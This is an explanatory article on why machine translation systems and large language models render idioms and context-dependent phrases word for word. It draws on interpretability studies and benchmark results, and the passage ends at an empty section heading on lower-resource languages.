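# Machine translation of idioms and context-dependent meaning: literal errors and the social harm they cause

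## Idioms, context and how translation software works

Machine translation uses software to turn text or speech in one language into another. Since the 1950s, it has had trouble with idioms, whose meaning does not follow from their individual words, and with sentences whose meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what situation. In both cases, the software can produce a fluent translation that has the wrong meaning.

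The French sentence "J'ai la pêche à mort" means that the speaker is in a terrific mood, but Google Translate turned it into "I have the peach to death." *Crossing the Threshold* (Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig, 2023) lists this among nine mistranslations collected from Google Translate and its German competitor DeepL at the end of 2022. A reader with no French would miss the good mood and might even take "to death" to suggest an allergy or a threat, but the sentence is odd enough to arouse suspicion. A Finnish example in the same collection is less obviously wrong. The original means that Roger may take a dim view of something, but Google's version, "Roger may like a hunchback", leads the reader to believe that he will be pleased.

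### Idioms and meaning in context

An idiom is a conventional phrase whose meaning nobody could work out from its words, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". Linguists call a phrase compositional when its meaning builds up from the meanings of its parts. "Kick the ball" is compositional and "kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, is not. Liu and colleagues turn this into a test for translation. Imagine a perfect translator, a function called TRANSLATE that never makes a mistake, and a phrase made of the words $x_1$ to $x_n$. The phrase needs non-compositional translation if

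$$\text{TRANSLATE}(x_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \text{TRANSLATE}(x_n) \neq \text{TRANSLATE}(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

where ⊕ joins the pieces in the word order of the target language. If translating the words one by one gives a different result from translating the phrase whole, word-for-word translation will fail. The test is broad, and as its inventors point out it also catches proper names and other fixed expressions. It can miss idioms, too. Languages in contact borrow each other's phrases, and Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, note that a borrowed idiom may survive a literal translation perfectly well, though this is rare.

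Many idioms can also be used literally. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) gives the example "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over", which describes kicking an actual bucket. The phrase is figurative when it means dying. A literal rendering is a word-for-word translation of a phrase that the speaker meant figuratively, like the peach example above. Even people sometimes struggle to tell the two uses apart. When Liu and colleagues asked native speakers to sort sentences into figurative and literal uses, agreement was 0.58 for French and 0.65 for Finnish, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

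Convention gives an idiom its meaning, and a good dictionary will list it. Context-dependent meaning comes partly from the speaker, the listener, the situation or earlier sentences. Slang is a borderline case, since "sick" means "impressive" when it describes a skateboard trick but "ill" in a clinic. Irony reverses the literal meaning, as when someone says "lovely weather" in a downpour. Politeness forms also depend on context. English has one "you" where French has the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", so someone translating "Can you help me?" into French has to know how the two people stand to each other. Japanese speakers often omit the subject, so "Tabemashita" is a complete sentence meaning that somebody ate, but the English translation has to say who. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be indirectly asking the host to shut the window. A dictionary can't settle these cases because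 the missing information is outside the sentence, so a translator who has only the sentence must guess.

### What a human translator can do with an idiom

The translation scholar Mona Baker described five strategies for translating idioms in 1992, which Dankers and colleagues summarise. The dataset of English idioms that Marmonier and colleagues built includes, for example, the sentence "As soon as the bill arrived, he vanished into thin air".

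The translator may find an idiom with the same meaning and nearly the same form, such as the German "sich in Luft auflösen" (to dissolve into air) for "vanish into thin air". Greek has an idiom with a similar meaning but a different form, "έγινε καπνός" (he became smoke), which is the version in the dataset. If the target language has neither, translators most often paraphrase, for instance with "he was suddenly gone". They can also borrow the phrase by leaving the English words in the Greek text, which makes sense only if readers know the expression or if its wording matters to the story. Or they can omit the idiom and write "As soon as the bill arrived, he vanished", which keeps the facts but loses some colour.

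Word-for-word translation is not among the five. It works well only when both languages share the image, and the translator has to know that they do. The available options also vary by language. Marmonier and colleagues looked for English idioms that had a ready but non-literal equivalent in the target language, and they could not use the same idioms for all nine target languages. Their final set had 163 sentences: 38 for Spanish, 20 for French and 15 for each of the other seven.

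### Neural machine translation step by step

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences and their translations. Most NMT systems use a design called the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Dankers and colleagues studied Transformers with six layers in each half.

The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point "pêche" has the same vector whether it means a peach, fishing or high spirits.

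The encoder then adjusts each vector in the light of the rest of the sentence, through a mechanism called attention. For token $i$, the network computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the sentence. The weights add up to one, and the new vector is a weighted average:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s vector. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel (eight times in the models of Dankers and colleagues) and passes the results to the next layer. If this works, the encoder produces different vectors for "pêche" in "J'ai la pêche" and "J'ai mangé la pêche" ("I ate the peach").

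The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it applies attention to the tokens it has already produced and, through what engineers call cross-attention, to the encoder's vectors for the source sentence. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

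where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Picking the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely sentence, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "I" the model assigns 0.6 to "have" and 0.3 to "feel". A program that always took the most likely word would choose "have" and drop "feel", but a beam of two keeps both. (Dankers and colleagues used a beam of five.) If the best continuation of "I have" is "the peach", with probability 0.4, and the best continuation of "I feel" is "great", with 0.9, the probabilities multiply to 0.24 and 0.27, so beam search picks "I feel great". But the search can only find translations that the model already rates highly, and if "great" had a probability of only 0.5, it would have picked "I have the peach".

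Those probabilities come from training. Developers collect a large set of $N$ source sentences, each with a reference translation, usually by a human, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the references as probable as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y^{(i)}_t \mid y^{(i)}_{<t}, x^{(i)}\right)$$

This objective trains the model to assign a high probability to the correct next token at every position $t$ in the reference for every sentence pair $i$, given the source sentence and the reference up to that point. The sum weights every token equally and has no term that marks a sentence as idiomatic. Since the words of an idiom appear far more often in their ordinary senses than in the idiom, training favours literal translations.

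### What changes with a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can also translate. Developers train it with nearly the same sum, but without the source sentence $x$, so the model learns to predict the next token of any text from the tokens before it. The text comes from web pages, books and conversations, where people use idioms and sometimes explain them, and it is mostly not paired with translations. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, including instructions to translate.

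LLMs handle idioms better than earlier systems did. Marmonier and colleagues attribute this to the models' large memory and the enormous volume of text they were trained on. The explanation is plausible, but they give it as background and did not test it.

The other difference is context. An NMT system typically translates one sentence at a time. Dankers and colleagues gave their models single sentences, and the engine inside the Firefox browser includes code for going through a page sentence by sentence, according to Mozilla's *The Bergamot Translator*. Given only "tabemashita", such a system cannot tell who ate. Most LLMs have no separate encoder and process the source text, the instructions and the translation so far as one sequence. That sequence can include a whole conversation and a note that the recipient is the writer's boss. It may therefore contain the missing information, although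 the model may not use it.

The two technologies now overlap. DeepL describes its current system as an LLM specialised for translation. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* describes two translation systems built from the company's LLaMA 3 language model. One has no separate encoder, while the other uses the older encoder–decoder layout and was trained partly on text without paired translations.

NMT is still used because it is fast and covers many languages. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Translate text*, says Google's NMT model has a delay of about a tenth of a second, making it up to 20 times faster than Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's general LLMs. It lists 189 languages for NMT and 19 for Google's translation LLM, a count that predates an expansion Google had scheduled for April 2025. The guide also says the translation LLM is far more likely to rewrite a sentence so that it sounds natural, while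 other models often stay "word-for-word". Google is describing its own product, but this difference is the one that matters for idioms.

### From phrase dictionaries to LLMs

Idioms were on the programme of the first conference on machine translation, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 1952. Its organiser, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, held the first full-time post in the field (Hutchins, 1997). *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine* (Bar-Hillel, 1952) was his reply to sceptics who had told him that idioms made machine translation impossible. His example was the German "es gibt", which means "there is" but is literally "it gives". Adding "is" to the dictionary entry for "gibt" would fix that phrase but break others, such as "sie gibt eine Puppe" ("she gives a doll"), which could come out as "she is a doll". He preferred a separate dictionary of phrases, which the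 machine would search first, with a mark against each phrase that could also be meant literally. Another participant guessed that covering a thousand idioms would prevent 90% of the failures. Bar-Hillel worried more about literal translations that "make sense but the wrong sense" than about gibberish, because the person correcting the output would have no way to notice the mistake.

Machine translation relied mainly on hand-written rules and dictionaries into the 1980s. From about 1990, researchers turned to statistical systems, which learned matching words and phrases from translated texts. Google Translate worked this way from its launch in 2006 until Google began moving it to neural machine translation (NMT) in 2016.

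The move from NMT to LLMs is under way but uneven. DeepL completed it in June 2026, having switched its programming interface over between 27 May and 15 June and removed the menu that let website users choose the older "Classic" model on 30 June. The social network X has replaced Google Translate as its main provider with Grok, the LLM of its sister company xAI. Social Media Today reports that X is also extending automatic display, in which a platform shows translated posts without the reader asking for them, to users worldwide. Firefox still runs NMT. Mozilla's *Training Pipeline* explains that the browser's page translation uses Mozilla's own models and Marian, the toolkit also behind the models that Dankers and colleagues studied. Microsoft's translation service for developers uses NMT by default and offers LLMs such as GPT-5.4 as an option. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06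 (GA)* (2026) recommends NMT for speed and describes LLM output as potentially more fluent and more sensitive to context.

Google Translate is the hardest to describe because its engine can vary with the country, the device and a menu setting. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes an early version of the LLM option that let some iPhone users choose between "Fast" and "Advanced". The "Advanced" setting used Gemini and covered only English with French or Spanish. On 12 December 2025 Google put Gemini into text translation in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) presented idioms and slang as the main gain, and showed "stole my thunder" translated as a Spanish phrase about stealing the limelight. Text translation elsewhere stayed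 on the older engine for months. In mid-September 2026 a Japanese technology blogger, 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, found that Android users in Japan could now pick "Advanced" or "Classic", but saw no such choice on the web or on iPhones. Live speech translation is updated on a separate schedule and began moving to Gemini 4 on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). Two people who type the same idiom into Google Translate may therefore get answers from different kinds of model, so an error rate for "Google Translate" means little without the date and the engine.

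## Why translation models render idioms word for word

Translating the words and joining the results gives a correct translation for most sentences. A translation model learns to do this from its training data, and it has to learn each idiom separately as an exception. The most direct evidence comes from Dankers and colleagues (2022) and Liu and colleagues (2023), but both studied encoder–decoder models, so their results are partly out of date. Research on how LLMs process idioms is newer, and little of it involves translation.

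### An idiom taken apart

A French sentence from the study by Liu and colleagues shows their test for non-compositional translation at work: "Il t'a fait une queue de poisson sur l'autoroute", said of a driver who has swerved in front of another car. Word by word, "fait" is "made", "queue" is "tail" and "poisson" is "fish". Putting the pieces in English order gives

$$\underbrace{\text{made a fish tail}}_{\text{parts translated, then joined}} \neq \underbrace{\text{cut off}}_{\text{phrase translated whole}}$$

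so the phrase needs non-compositional translation. The human reference was "He cut you off on the freeway". A model that Liu and colleagues trained produced "He made you a fish tail on the highway", which is what the parts add up to.

At a fishmonger's, though, "queue de poisson" does mean "fish tail", and the word-for-word translation is correct. A model has to learn both what the phrase means as a whole and when that meaning applies.

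### A language with one exception

Liu and colleagues built an artificial language because nobody can control how often an idiom occurs in a real one. Its source tokens are the digits 0 to 9, and its target tokens are the numbers 10 to 19. Translation adds 10 to each token, so "3 7 5" becomes "13 17 15". The only exception, which stands in for an idiom, is that "0 1" becomes "12" instead of "10 11". Sentences have at most six tokens.

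They generated training sets of 100,000 to 10 million sentences, in which the exception occurred between 10 and 1 million times, and trained Transformers with 3, 8 or 16 layers in each half. In one version, random tokens surrounded the exception. In another, they added a source token that appeared only before "0 1", so the context perfectly predicted the exception. They averaged the results over five training runs.

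The smallest model translated the exception literally every time until the exception appeared in roughly 10% of the training data. Around that point, the model began to translate it correctly every time. Larger models changed more gradually. When the context signalled the exception, the models needed fewer examples, but the overall pattern was similar. Accuracy on the exception fell as the models and the training sets grew, which Liu and colleagues had not expected and do not explain.

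The 10% figure doesn't show how common a French or Finnish idiom has to be for a model to translate it correctly. Hardly any idiom appears in one sentence out of ten, yet the commercial systems of 2022 got some idioms right. The artificial language is also far more regular than a real one, which probably makes the model more likely to apply the general rule and so raises the threshold. The task is too easy in another way, because "0 1" has no literal use and the model never has to choose between two readings. Accuracy fell as the models got larger, but that may not hold for today's LLMs, which are much larger still and handle idioms better. The results support more modest conclusions: a model can apply the general rule to an exception it has seen many times, and both repetition and a clear context help it get the exception right.

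### Why frequency matters

The training objective accounts for much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an English–Dutch model trains on 100 million target words. "Bucket" occurs 10,000 times in the English text, 100 of them in "kick the bucket". A model that treats "bucket" the same way everywhere does best by giving "emmer", the Dutch word for a pail, a probability of 0.99 and the figurative translation 0.01. Compared with a model that tells the two uses apart perfectly, its extra loss for each "bucket" is on average

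$$-(0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) \approx 0.056$$

Over 10,000 occurrences that comes to 560, or about 0.0000056 for each word of training data. Learning the idiom therefore barely improves the total, and until the model learns it, it outputs "emmer" every time. Developers usually stop training when the loss on a general sample of sentences levels off. As Liu and colleagues point out, such a sample may contain few idioms, so nobody may notice that the model translates them badly.

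Some evidence from real languages suggests that translation systems handle common idioms better than rare ones. Liu and colleagues ran film subtitles in French, Finnish and Japanese through Google Translate and DeepL. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the wording overlaps with a human translation. DeepL's French output scored 0.16 for figurative uses and 0.22 for literal uses of phrases from the same list. They then sorted the idioms into five groups by how often they occurred in the subtitles, leaving out the rarest group because it had too few examples. Scores were higher for the more frequent idioms.

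This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The companies do not publish their training data, so the subtitle counts are a stand-in for it. Common idioms may also be easier to translate for other reasons, such as having an established English equivalent.

### How often models fell back on the literal

Dankers and colleagues used ready-made Transformers that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. They gave the models about 37,000 sentences, covering 1,482 idioms, from MAGPIE, a collection of English text in which annotators have marked each idiom as figurative or literal.

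MAGPIE contains no translations to check the output against, so the researchers used a rule of thumb. Each idiom has at least one keyword, usually a noun such as "bucket". They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of a keyword, and as a paraphrase otherwise.

By this measure, the models translated between 76% (Swedish and Spanish) and 82% (Danish) of figurative uses word for word, compared with 91% to 95% of literal uses, where word for word is normally right. The models distinguished the two to some extent, but they usually translated both word for word.

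To check the rule of thumb, one speaker of each target language reviewed 350 translations. They agreed with 75% to 88% of the "paraphrase" labels on figurative uses and with 74% to 97% of the "word for word" labels. More fundamentally, the rule does not test whether a paraphrase is correct. The Dutch model often translated "to boot", in the sense of "as well", as "opstarten", which means to start up a computer. This counted as a paraphrase because "opstarten" is not a translation of the footwear. Some word-for-word translations are also correct, since Dutch speakers, too, say that two things go "hand in hand". The 76% to 82% is therefore a rate of literal translation, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

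A side experiment on the Dutch model helps show whether literal translations arise because the training data lacks paraphrases or because the model fails to learn them. Dankers and colleagues looked up the idioms in the model's training data, taking up to 500 examples of each. The reference translations paraphrased the idiom 54% of the time. On those sentences, the model still translated the idiom word for word 51% of the time, even though it had been trained on the paraphrase. Dankers and colleagues suspect that many of these idioms were too rare, which fits the arithmetic above.

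### What happens inside an encoder–decoder model

Dankers and colleagues compared the attention weights for figurative idioms that the model paraphrased with those for literal uses that it translated word for word.

In the encoder, the words of a paraphrased idiom drew more on one another and less on the nouns around them. The encoder processed the idiom more like a single long word. This is surprising because context distinguishes "in culinary school, I felt at sea" from "the sailors were at sea", so one might expect an ambiguous phrase to draw on it more. The attention weights from the surrounding words to the idiom barely differed.

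The decoder also drew much less on the idiom's noun in the source sentence when producing a paraphrase, and more on the marker that ends the sentence. In earlier work on BERT, another Transformer, researchers interpreted attention to such markers as a way of collecting no information. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the encoder signals a figurative use and the decoder then supplies the paraphrase largely from memory, much as a language model would.

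These patterns held in all seven languages and in most checks for other explanations, such as the length of the idiom. When the comparison covered only idioms in their standard form, however, the paraphrased figurative uses still drew consistently more on their own words, but figurative uses as a whole did not.

Researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain, so Dankers and colleagues also examined the model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token at each layer. They used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of vectors have in common after allowing for differences in how each layer arranges its information. The hidden states of nouns in figurative idioms changed more from one layer to the next than those of nouns in literal uses, while nouns elsewhere in the sentence showed no such difference. The researchers then stopped the other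 tokens from attending to one noun and measured how those tokens' hidden states changed. Hiding a noun inside a figurative idiom had a large effect on the idiom's other words. Hiding a noun in the context affected a figurative idiom less than a literal one, and both results match the attention weights.

None of this establishes that the grouping causes the paraphrase, and for that they had to interfere with the model. They trained a simple classifier to predict from an idiom's hidden states whether the model would paraphrase it or translate it literally. They then erased the information that the classifier relied on. If $W$ holds the classifier's weights and $H$ the hidden states, the method finds a projection $P$ such that

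$$W P H = 0$$

which leaves the classifier with nothing to go on. They repeated this with 50 classifiers and then reran sentences that the model had previously paraphrased.

After the intervention, on average, between 27% (Swedish) and 40% (Spanish) of an idiom's paraphrases became word-for-word translations. In one example, the English source described management as "absent across the board in Britain". The model first translated the idiom into natural Danish as "over hele linjen" (along the whole line), but after the intervention it wrote "på tværs af bestyrelsen" (across the board of directors). The attention weights also moved towards the pattern for literal uses.

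Dankers and colleagues think this confirms a causal link between attention and paraphrasing, but their control experiment gives reason for more caution. When they erased information about how common the idiom's words were, 27% to 34% of the paraphrases turned literal, and for German and Swedish the success rate was identical to that of the main experiment. The paraphrases were evidently fragile. Several kinds of damage to the hidden states made the model revert to a literal translation, so it is harder to say that the main experiment isolated a specific signal for figurative meaning.

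### Idioms inside large language models

Most LLMs have no separate encoder, so the findings about cross-attention have no direct counterpart in them. The grouping of an idiom's words does.

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied eight English idioms in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. He compared sentences such as "That was a piece of cake", "That was a slice of cake" and "That was easy". If the model represents the idiom's meaning, its hidden state at "cake" should be closer to the one for "easy" when "cake" follows "piece of" than when it follows "slice of". By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered phrases. Gomes then replaced parts of the computation with the corresponding parts from an altered sentence to find which ones the figurative meaning depended on. Information moved between the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to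 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. This early processing also made the idiom's words attend to one another more strongly in later layers, which resembles what Dankers and colleagues saw in the encoder.

Some attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, helped process many idioms, and one mattered for six of the eight. That head matched "kicked" with "bucket" and "hit" with "sack", but most mixed pairs, such as "missed" and "bucket", scored far lower. It was therefore not responding to a general property of being an idiom, and the model seems to learn the pairings one idiom at a time. If that holds more widely, learning a thousand idioms would not enable a model to work out what a new one means, and rare idioms would remain a problem.

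Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, examined what happens to an idiom's literal meaning. They gave Llama 3.2-1B openings such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and measured the probability of continuations that suit dying ("old", "sick") and of those that suit kicking ("angry", "mad"). Disabling attention at the idiom's words in layer 1 lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The early layers were therefore retrieving the figurative meaning and suppressing the literal one.

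The model also kept the literal meaning. The figurative reading reached the final prediction mainly through the word after the idiom, here "because", while a more direct route from the idiom favoured the literal reading. Oh and colleagues found similar patterns in another Llama model and two Qwen models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. A model that keeps both readings available can still correct itself when the context demands it, but it can also end up with the wrong reading.

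It is unclear how far these findings generalise. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) tested how easily a simple classifier could separate idiomatic from conventional sentences at each layer. In Llama 3.2-1B the difference was weak in the early layers and clear from the middle onwards, whereas in Gemma 3-1B it was clearest at the start and then faded. The Llama result is compatible with Oh and colleagues' findings, since a layer can help to retrieve an idiom's meaning before a classifier can easily detect that the sentence is idiomatic. But it suggests that "idioms are processed in the early layers" is too simple as a general rule. All three studies used small models. Gomes and Oh and colleagues show how an LLM could arrive at the figurative meaning, but neither tested whether it does so when translating.

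The evidence on frequency is also more complicated for LLMs. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) counted an idiom as memorised if a model could supply its last word, for instance "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". They then asked the model to choose the idiom's meaning from five options. Across four models and six languages, accuracy was always higher for memorised idioms, by 4 to 16 percentage points. But GPT-4o still chose the right meaning for 90% of the English idioms it had failed to complete, and example sentences helped all the models.

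Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, asked 13 models, all now old, to label English idioms as figurative or literal, using sentences in which the idiom's wording was the same for both. They estimated each idiom's frequency from a web corpus of 52 billion words. For nine of the models, accuracy did not consistently rise with frequency. With more common idioms, the models tended to get better at identifying literal uses and worse at identifying figurative ones. Mi and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on both uses of the common phrases and favoured the literal one, though they did not test this. Labelling a phrase is a different task from translating it, so the result does not overturn the subtitle study. But it is a reason to consider what a phrase usually meant in the training text, as well as how often it appeared.

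### When a literal phrase comes out as an idiom

A model can also make the opposite mistake and translate a literal phrase as an idiom. Once it treats "kick the bucket" as a unit, its translation depends on how people use the whole phrase. If 99 of every 100 occurrences mean "die", the model loses very little by choosing "die" every time, even though it gets the remaining one wrong. It could then translate a sentence about a farmhand who stubbed his toe kicking a bucket as a report of his death.

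A classifier tested in *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) labelled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic, although "lightly" and "to move it aside" leave little doubt that the phrase is literal. Many of the models that Mi and colleagues tested also tended to label literal phrases as idiomatic. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled every figurative example correctly for 93% of the idioms, but labelled every literal example correctly for only 25%.

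This tendency persisted in much stronger models. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects, most with both a figurative and a literal context. The models had to choose the meaning of the phrase from four options, so guessing would give 25%.

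| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| Twelve with less training data, such as Yoruba and Tamil | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

The gap is widest in the languages for which the models had the most text, as one would expect if they had memorised the figurative meanings so well that context could not override them. The wording of the test may exaggerate the problem, though. The question was "What does the phrase mean?", and the options included the idiom's dictionary meaning, which a person might well pick too. Translators never face such a question. The native speakers also wrote the literal sentences specifically for the test, and some idioms rarely occur literally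 in ordinary text.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest how the error could arise. When a preceding sentence called for the literal reading, the early layers of Llama 3.2-1B still retrieved some of the figurative one, but more weakly. Layers 3 to 7 then used the context to favour the literal reading. If this correction is too weak, the model will settle on the figurative reading. More context should therefore help, and it did in tests by Almheiri and colleagues. In the twelve languages with the least training data, average accuracy across all the models rose from 47% with a single sentence to 54% with a short conversation.

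There is little evidence from translation itself. Dankers and colleagues counted 5% to 9% of literal uses as paraphrased, but their checkers agreed with that label as little as 32% of the time (for Italian), so the true rate in those models was probably lower. An LLM could well mistake literal phrases for idioms more often than those models did, because it has learned more idioms, but the comprehension tests don't measure how often the mistake appears in a finished translation.

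## How often current systems get idioms wrong

*Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) provided the first sign that LLMs translate less literally than NMT systems. Its opening example is "He survived by the skin of his teeth". An NMT system translated this word for word as "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents", while OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse" (he only just survived).

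To find out whether this was typical, the researchers compared two GPT models with Microsoft Translator and a Facebook NMT system that had won a major translation competition in 2021. They used software that matches each source word with its counterpart in the translation, and counted the words left unmatched. "Skin" has a counterpart in the first French sentence but not in the second, so a less literal translation should leave more words unmatched. On 5,712 English sentences containing idioms, a GPT model left 18.1% of the words unmatched, compared with 13.7% and 14.5% for the NMT systems. Human annotators also compared GPT's translations of general text with Microsoft's, using 100 pairs in each of six language directions. They judged Microsoft's translation more literal more often in every direction, though by only four translations in two of them.

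An unmatched word is weak evidence that a system translated an idiom's meaning, because a system that drops the idiom also leaves its words unmatched. Raunak and colleagues claimed only a tendency and did not report an error rate. Later studies of Chinese, Urdu and Moroccan Arabic partly support them. In each study, the best LLM beat the NMT systems on the same sentences but still made many mistakes.

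### Errors in 900 Chinese translations

In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had nine systems translate Chinese texts into English, with 25 texts each from news sites, general web pages, Wikipedia and the social network Weibo. Three native Chinese speakers fluent in English checked every translation. They marked the words that stood for each idiom and either accepted them or chose an error type.

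| Error type | What the Chinese meant | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Asking too many questions only makes trouble for yourself | "will only bring them problems" |
| Partial | The captured soldiers were utterly terrified | "a bit terrified" |
| Literal | A dying man says that he has lived in poverty | "I have no merits in this life" |
| No translation | Apart from an uninvited snake, the plane carried four passengers | "four other passengers on board, including the snake" |
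| Addition | A scholar of drama knew about everything | "knowledgeable and passionate in all aspects" |
| Unnatural | A good warrior wins no spectacular victories | "does not achieve a glaring victory" |
| Repetition | Father and son should be like brothers | "like that of a brother and a brother" |

Word-for-word translations did not always count as errors. The headline "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance is aimed at Pei Gong" was acceptable because the writer was alluding to the historical story behind the idiom.

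The annotators found errors in 452 of the 900 translations. Mistranslations were the most common, with 128, followed by 105 partial translations, 90 literal ones and 74 in which the idiom was missing or still in Chinese. Literal translations made up only a fifth of the errors. The total depends heavily on which systems Yang and colleagues chose, since two weak ones, Alma and mT0, rarely got more than a quarter of the idioms right. GPT-4 did best, with errors in 28% of its translations. Most of its errors were mistranslations or partial translations, whereas Google Translate was often literal. The annotators rated only 6% of GPT-4's errors as minor.

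The 28% is a rough figure because it comes from only 100 texts translated by GPT-4. The true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 37%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o got more than 80% of the idioms right in news, but only about half on general web pages and 60% on social media. The annotators sometimes disagreed about the type of error, and their agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, before the researchers settled the disputed cases. For example, translating an idiom for feigned affection simply as "false" could count as a mistranslation or a partial translation.

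Yang and colleagues also drew equal numbers of texts from five groups of idioms, sorted by how common they were, so rare idioms made up a larger share than they would in ordinary reading. The systems did no worse on rare idioms than on common ones, although one would expect the larger share of rare idioms to raise the error rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the film-subtitle results of Liu and colleagues. With only five texts per group from each source, the Chinese study is too small to show whether an idiom's rarity affects the error rate.

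The study also cannot show whether models improved from one generation to the next, because older and newer systems translated different texts. To reduce the chance that a model had seen a text in training, the researchers gave the five older systems, including GPT-4, texts from 2023 and the four newer ones, including GPT-4o, texts from 2024. Newer models have since superseded the LLMs in the study, so the 28% figure is for a system that few people would now choose.

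### Choosing an equivalent idiom

Yang and colleagues accepted translations that conveyed an idiom's meaning in plain words. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, set a narrower task, in which the model had to find an idiom in the target language with the same meaning. They matched 18,785 pairs of idioms in nine languages by comparing their English definitions in Wiktionary. Models saw each idiom without a surrounding sentence and picked its equivalent from four options.

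One question used a Chinese idiom for a ruthless person, literally "kill people without blinking". The right answer was "fish-blooded". The wrong options were a literal translation ("kill without blinking an eye"), an idiom that shares a word or image with it ("bat an eyelash") and one with the opposite meaning ("have a heart of gold"). The model in this example chose the literal translation.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the right idiom and the percentage on which it chose the literal translation. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

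| Model | Right, into Chinese | Literal, into Chinese | Right, into English | Literal, into English | Right, other languages | Literal, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 17.7 | 65.0 | 24.8 | 62.9 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 56.2 | 27.8 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 69.2 | 18.0 | 65.4 | 24.5 | 54.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3 | 24.1 | 53.3 | 27.8 | 43.4 | 46.4 |
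| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 41.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 52.5 |

For every model in the table, the literal translation was the most common wrong answer. The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both did better with it. DeepSeek chose fewer literal translations. Qwen, a much smaller model, mostly stopped choosing the other two kinds of wrong answer, but when translating into Chinese or English it chose the literal translation more often than it had without reasoning.

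These percentages are a poor guide to how often a translation would mislead someone. Most English speakers would understand "kill without blinking an eye", perhaps more easily than "fish-blooded". The answer key also has faults. When people checked 200 of the Chinese–English pairs, they judged 65.5% to be fully equivalent and another 24% partly so. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable.

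Ye and colleagues also asked models to produce an equivalent idiom themselves. They scored each answer on how similar its meaning was to that of the expected idiom, using a numerical measure. The models succeeded only 12% to 25% of the time by the stricter of two cut-offs, but that cut-off is too harsh. For a Chinese idiom about throwing money into the sea, the expected answer was "fool away". Two models offered "pour money down the drain", which is better English and which the researchers accepted, but it fell below the cut-off.

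In a hand check of 189 intelligible answers from Qwen3-8B, 53 (28%) were suitable idioms and 40 gave the right meaning in plain words, so the model conveyed the meaning 49% of the time. Another 60 were literal translations, and 36 were wrong in some other way. In a second set of 189 answers, where the model also received an English definition of the idiom, 123 were suitable idioms and only six were literal. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in knowing what the original idiom meant.

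### Languages with less training data

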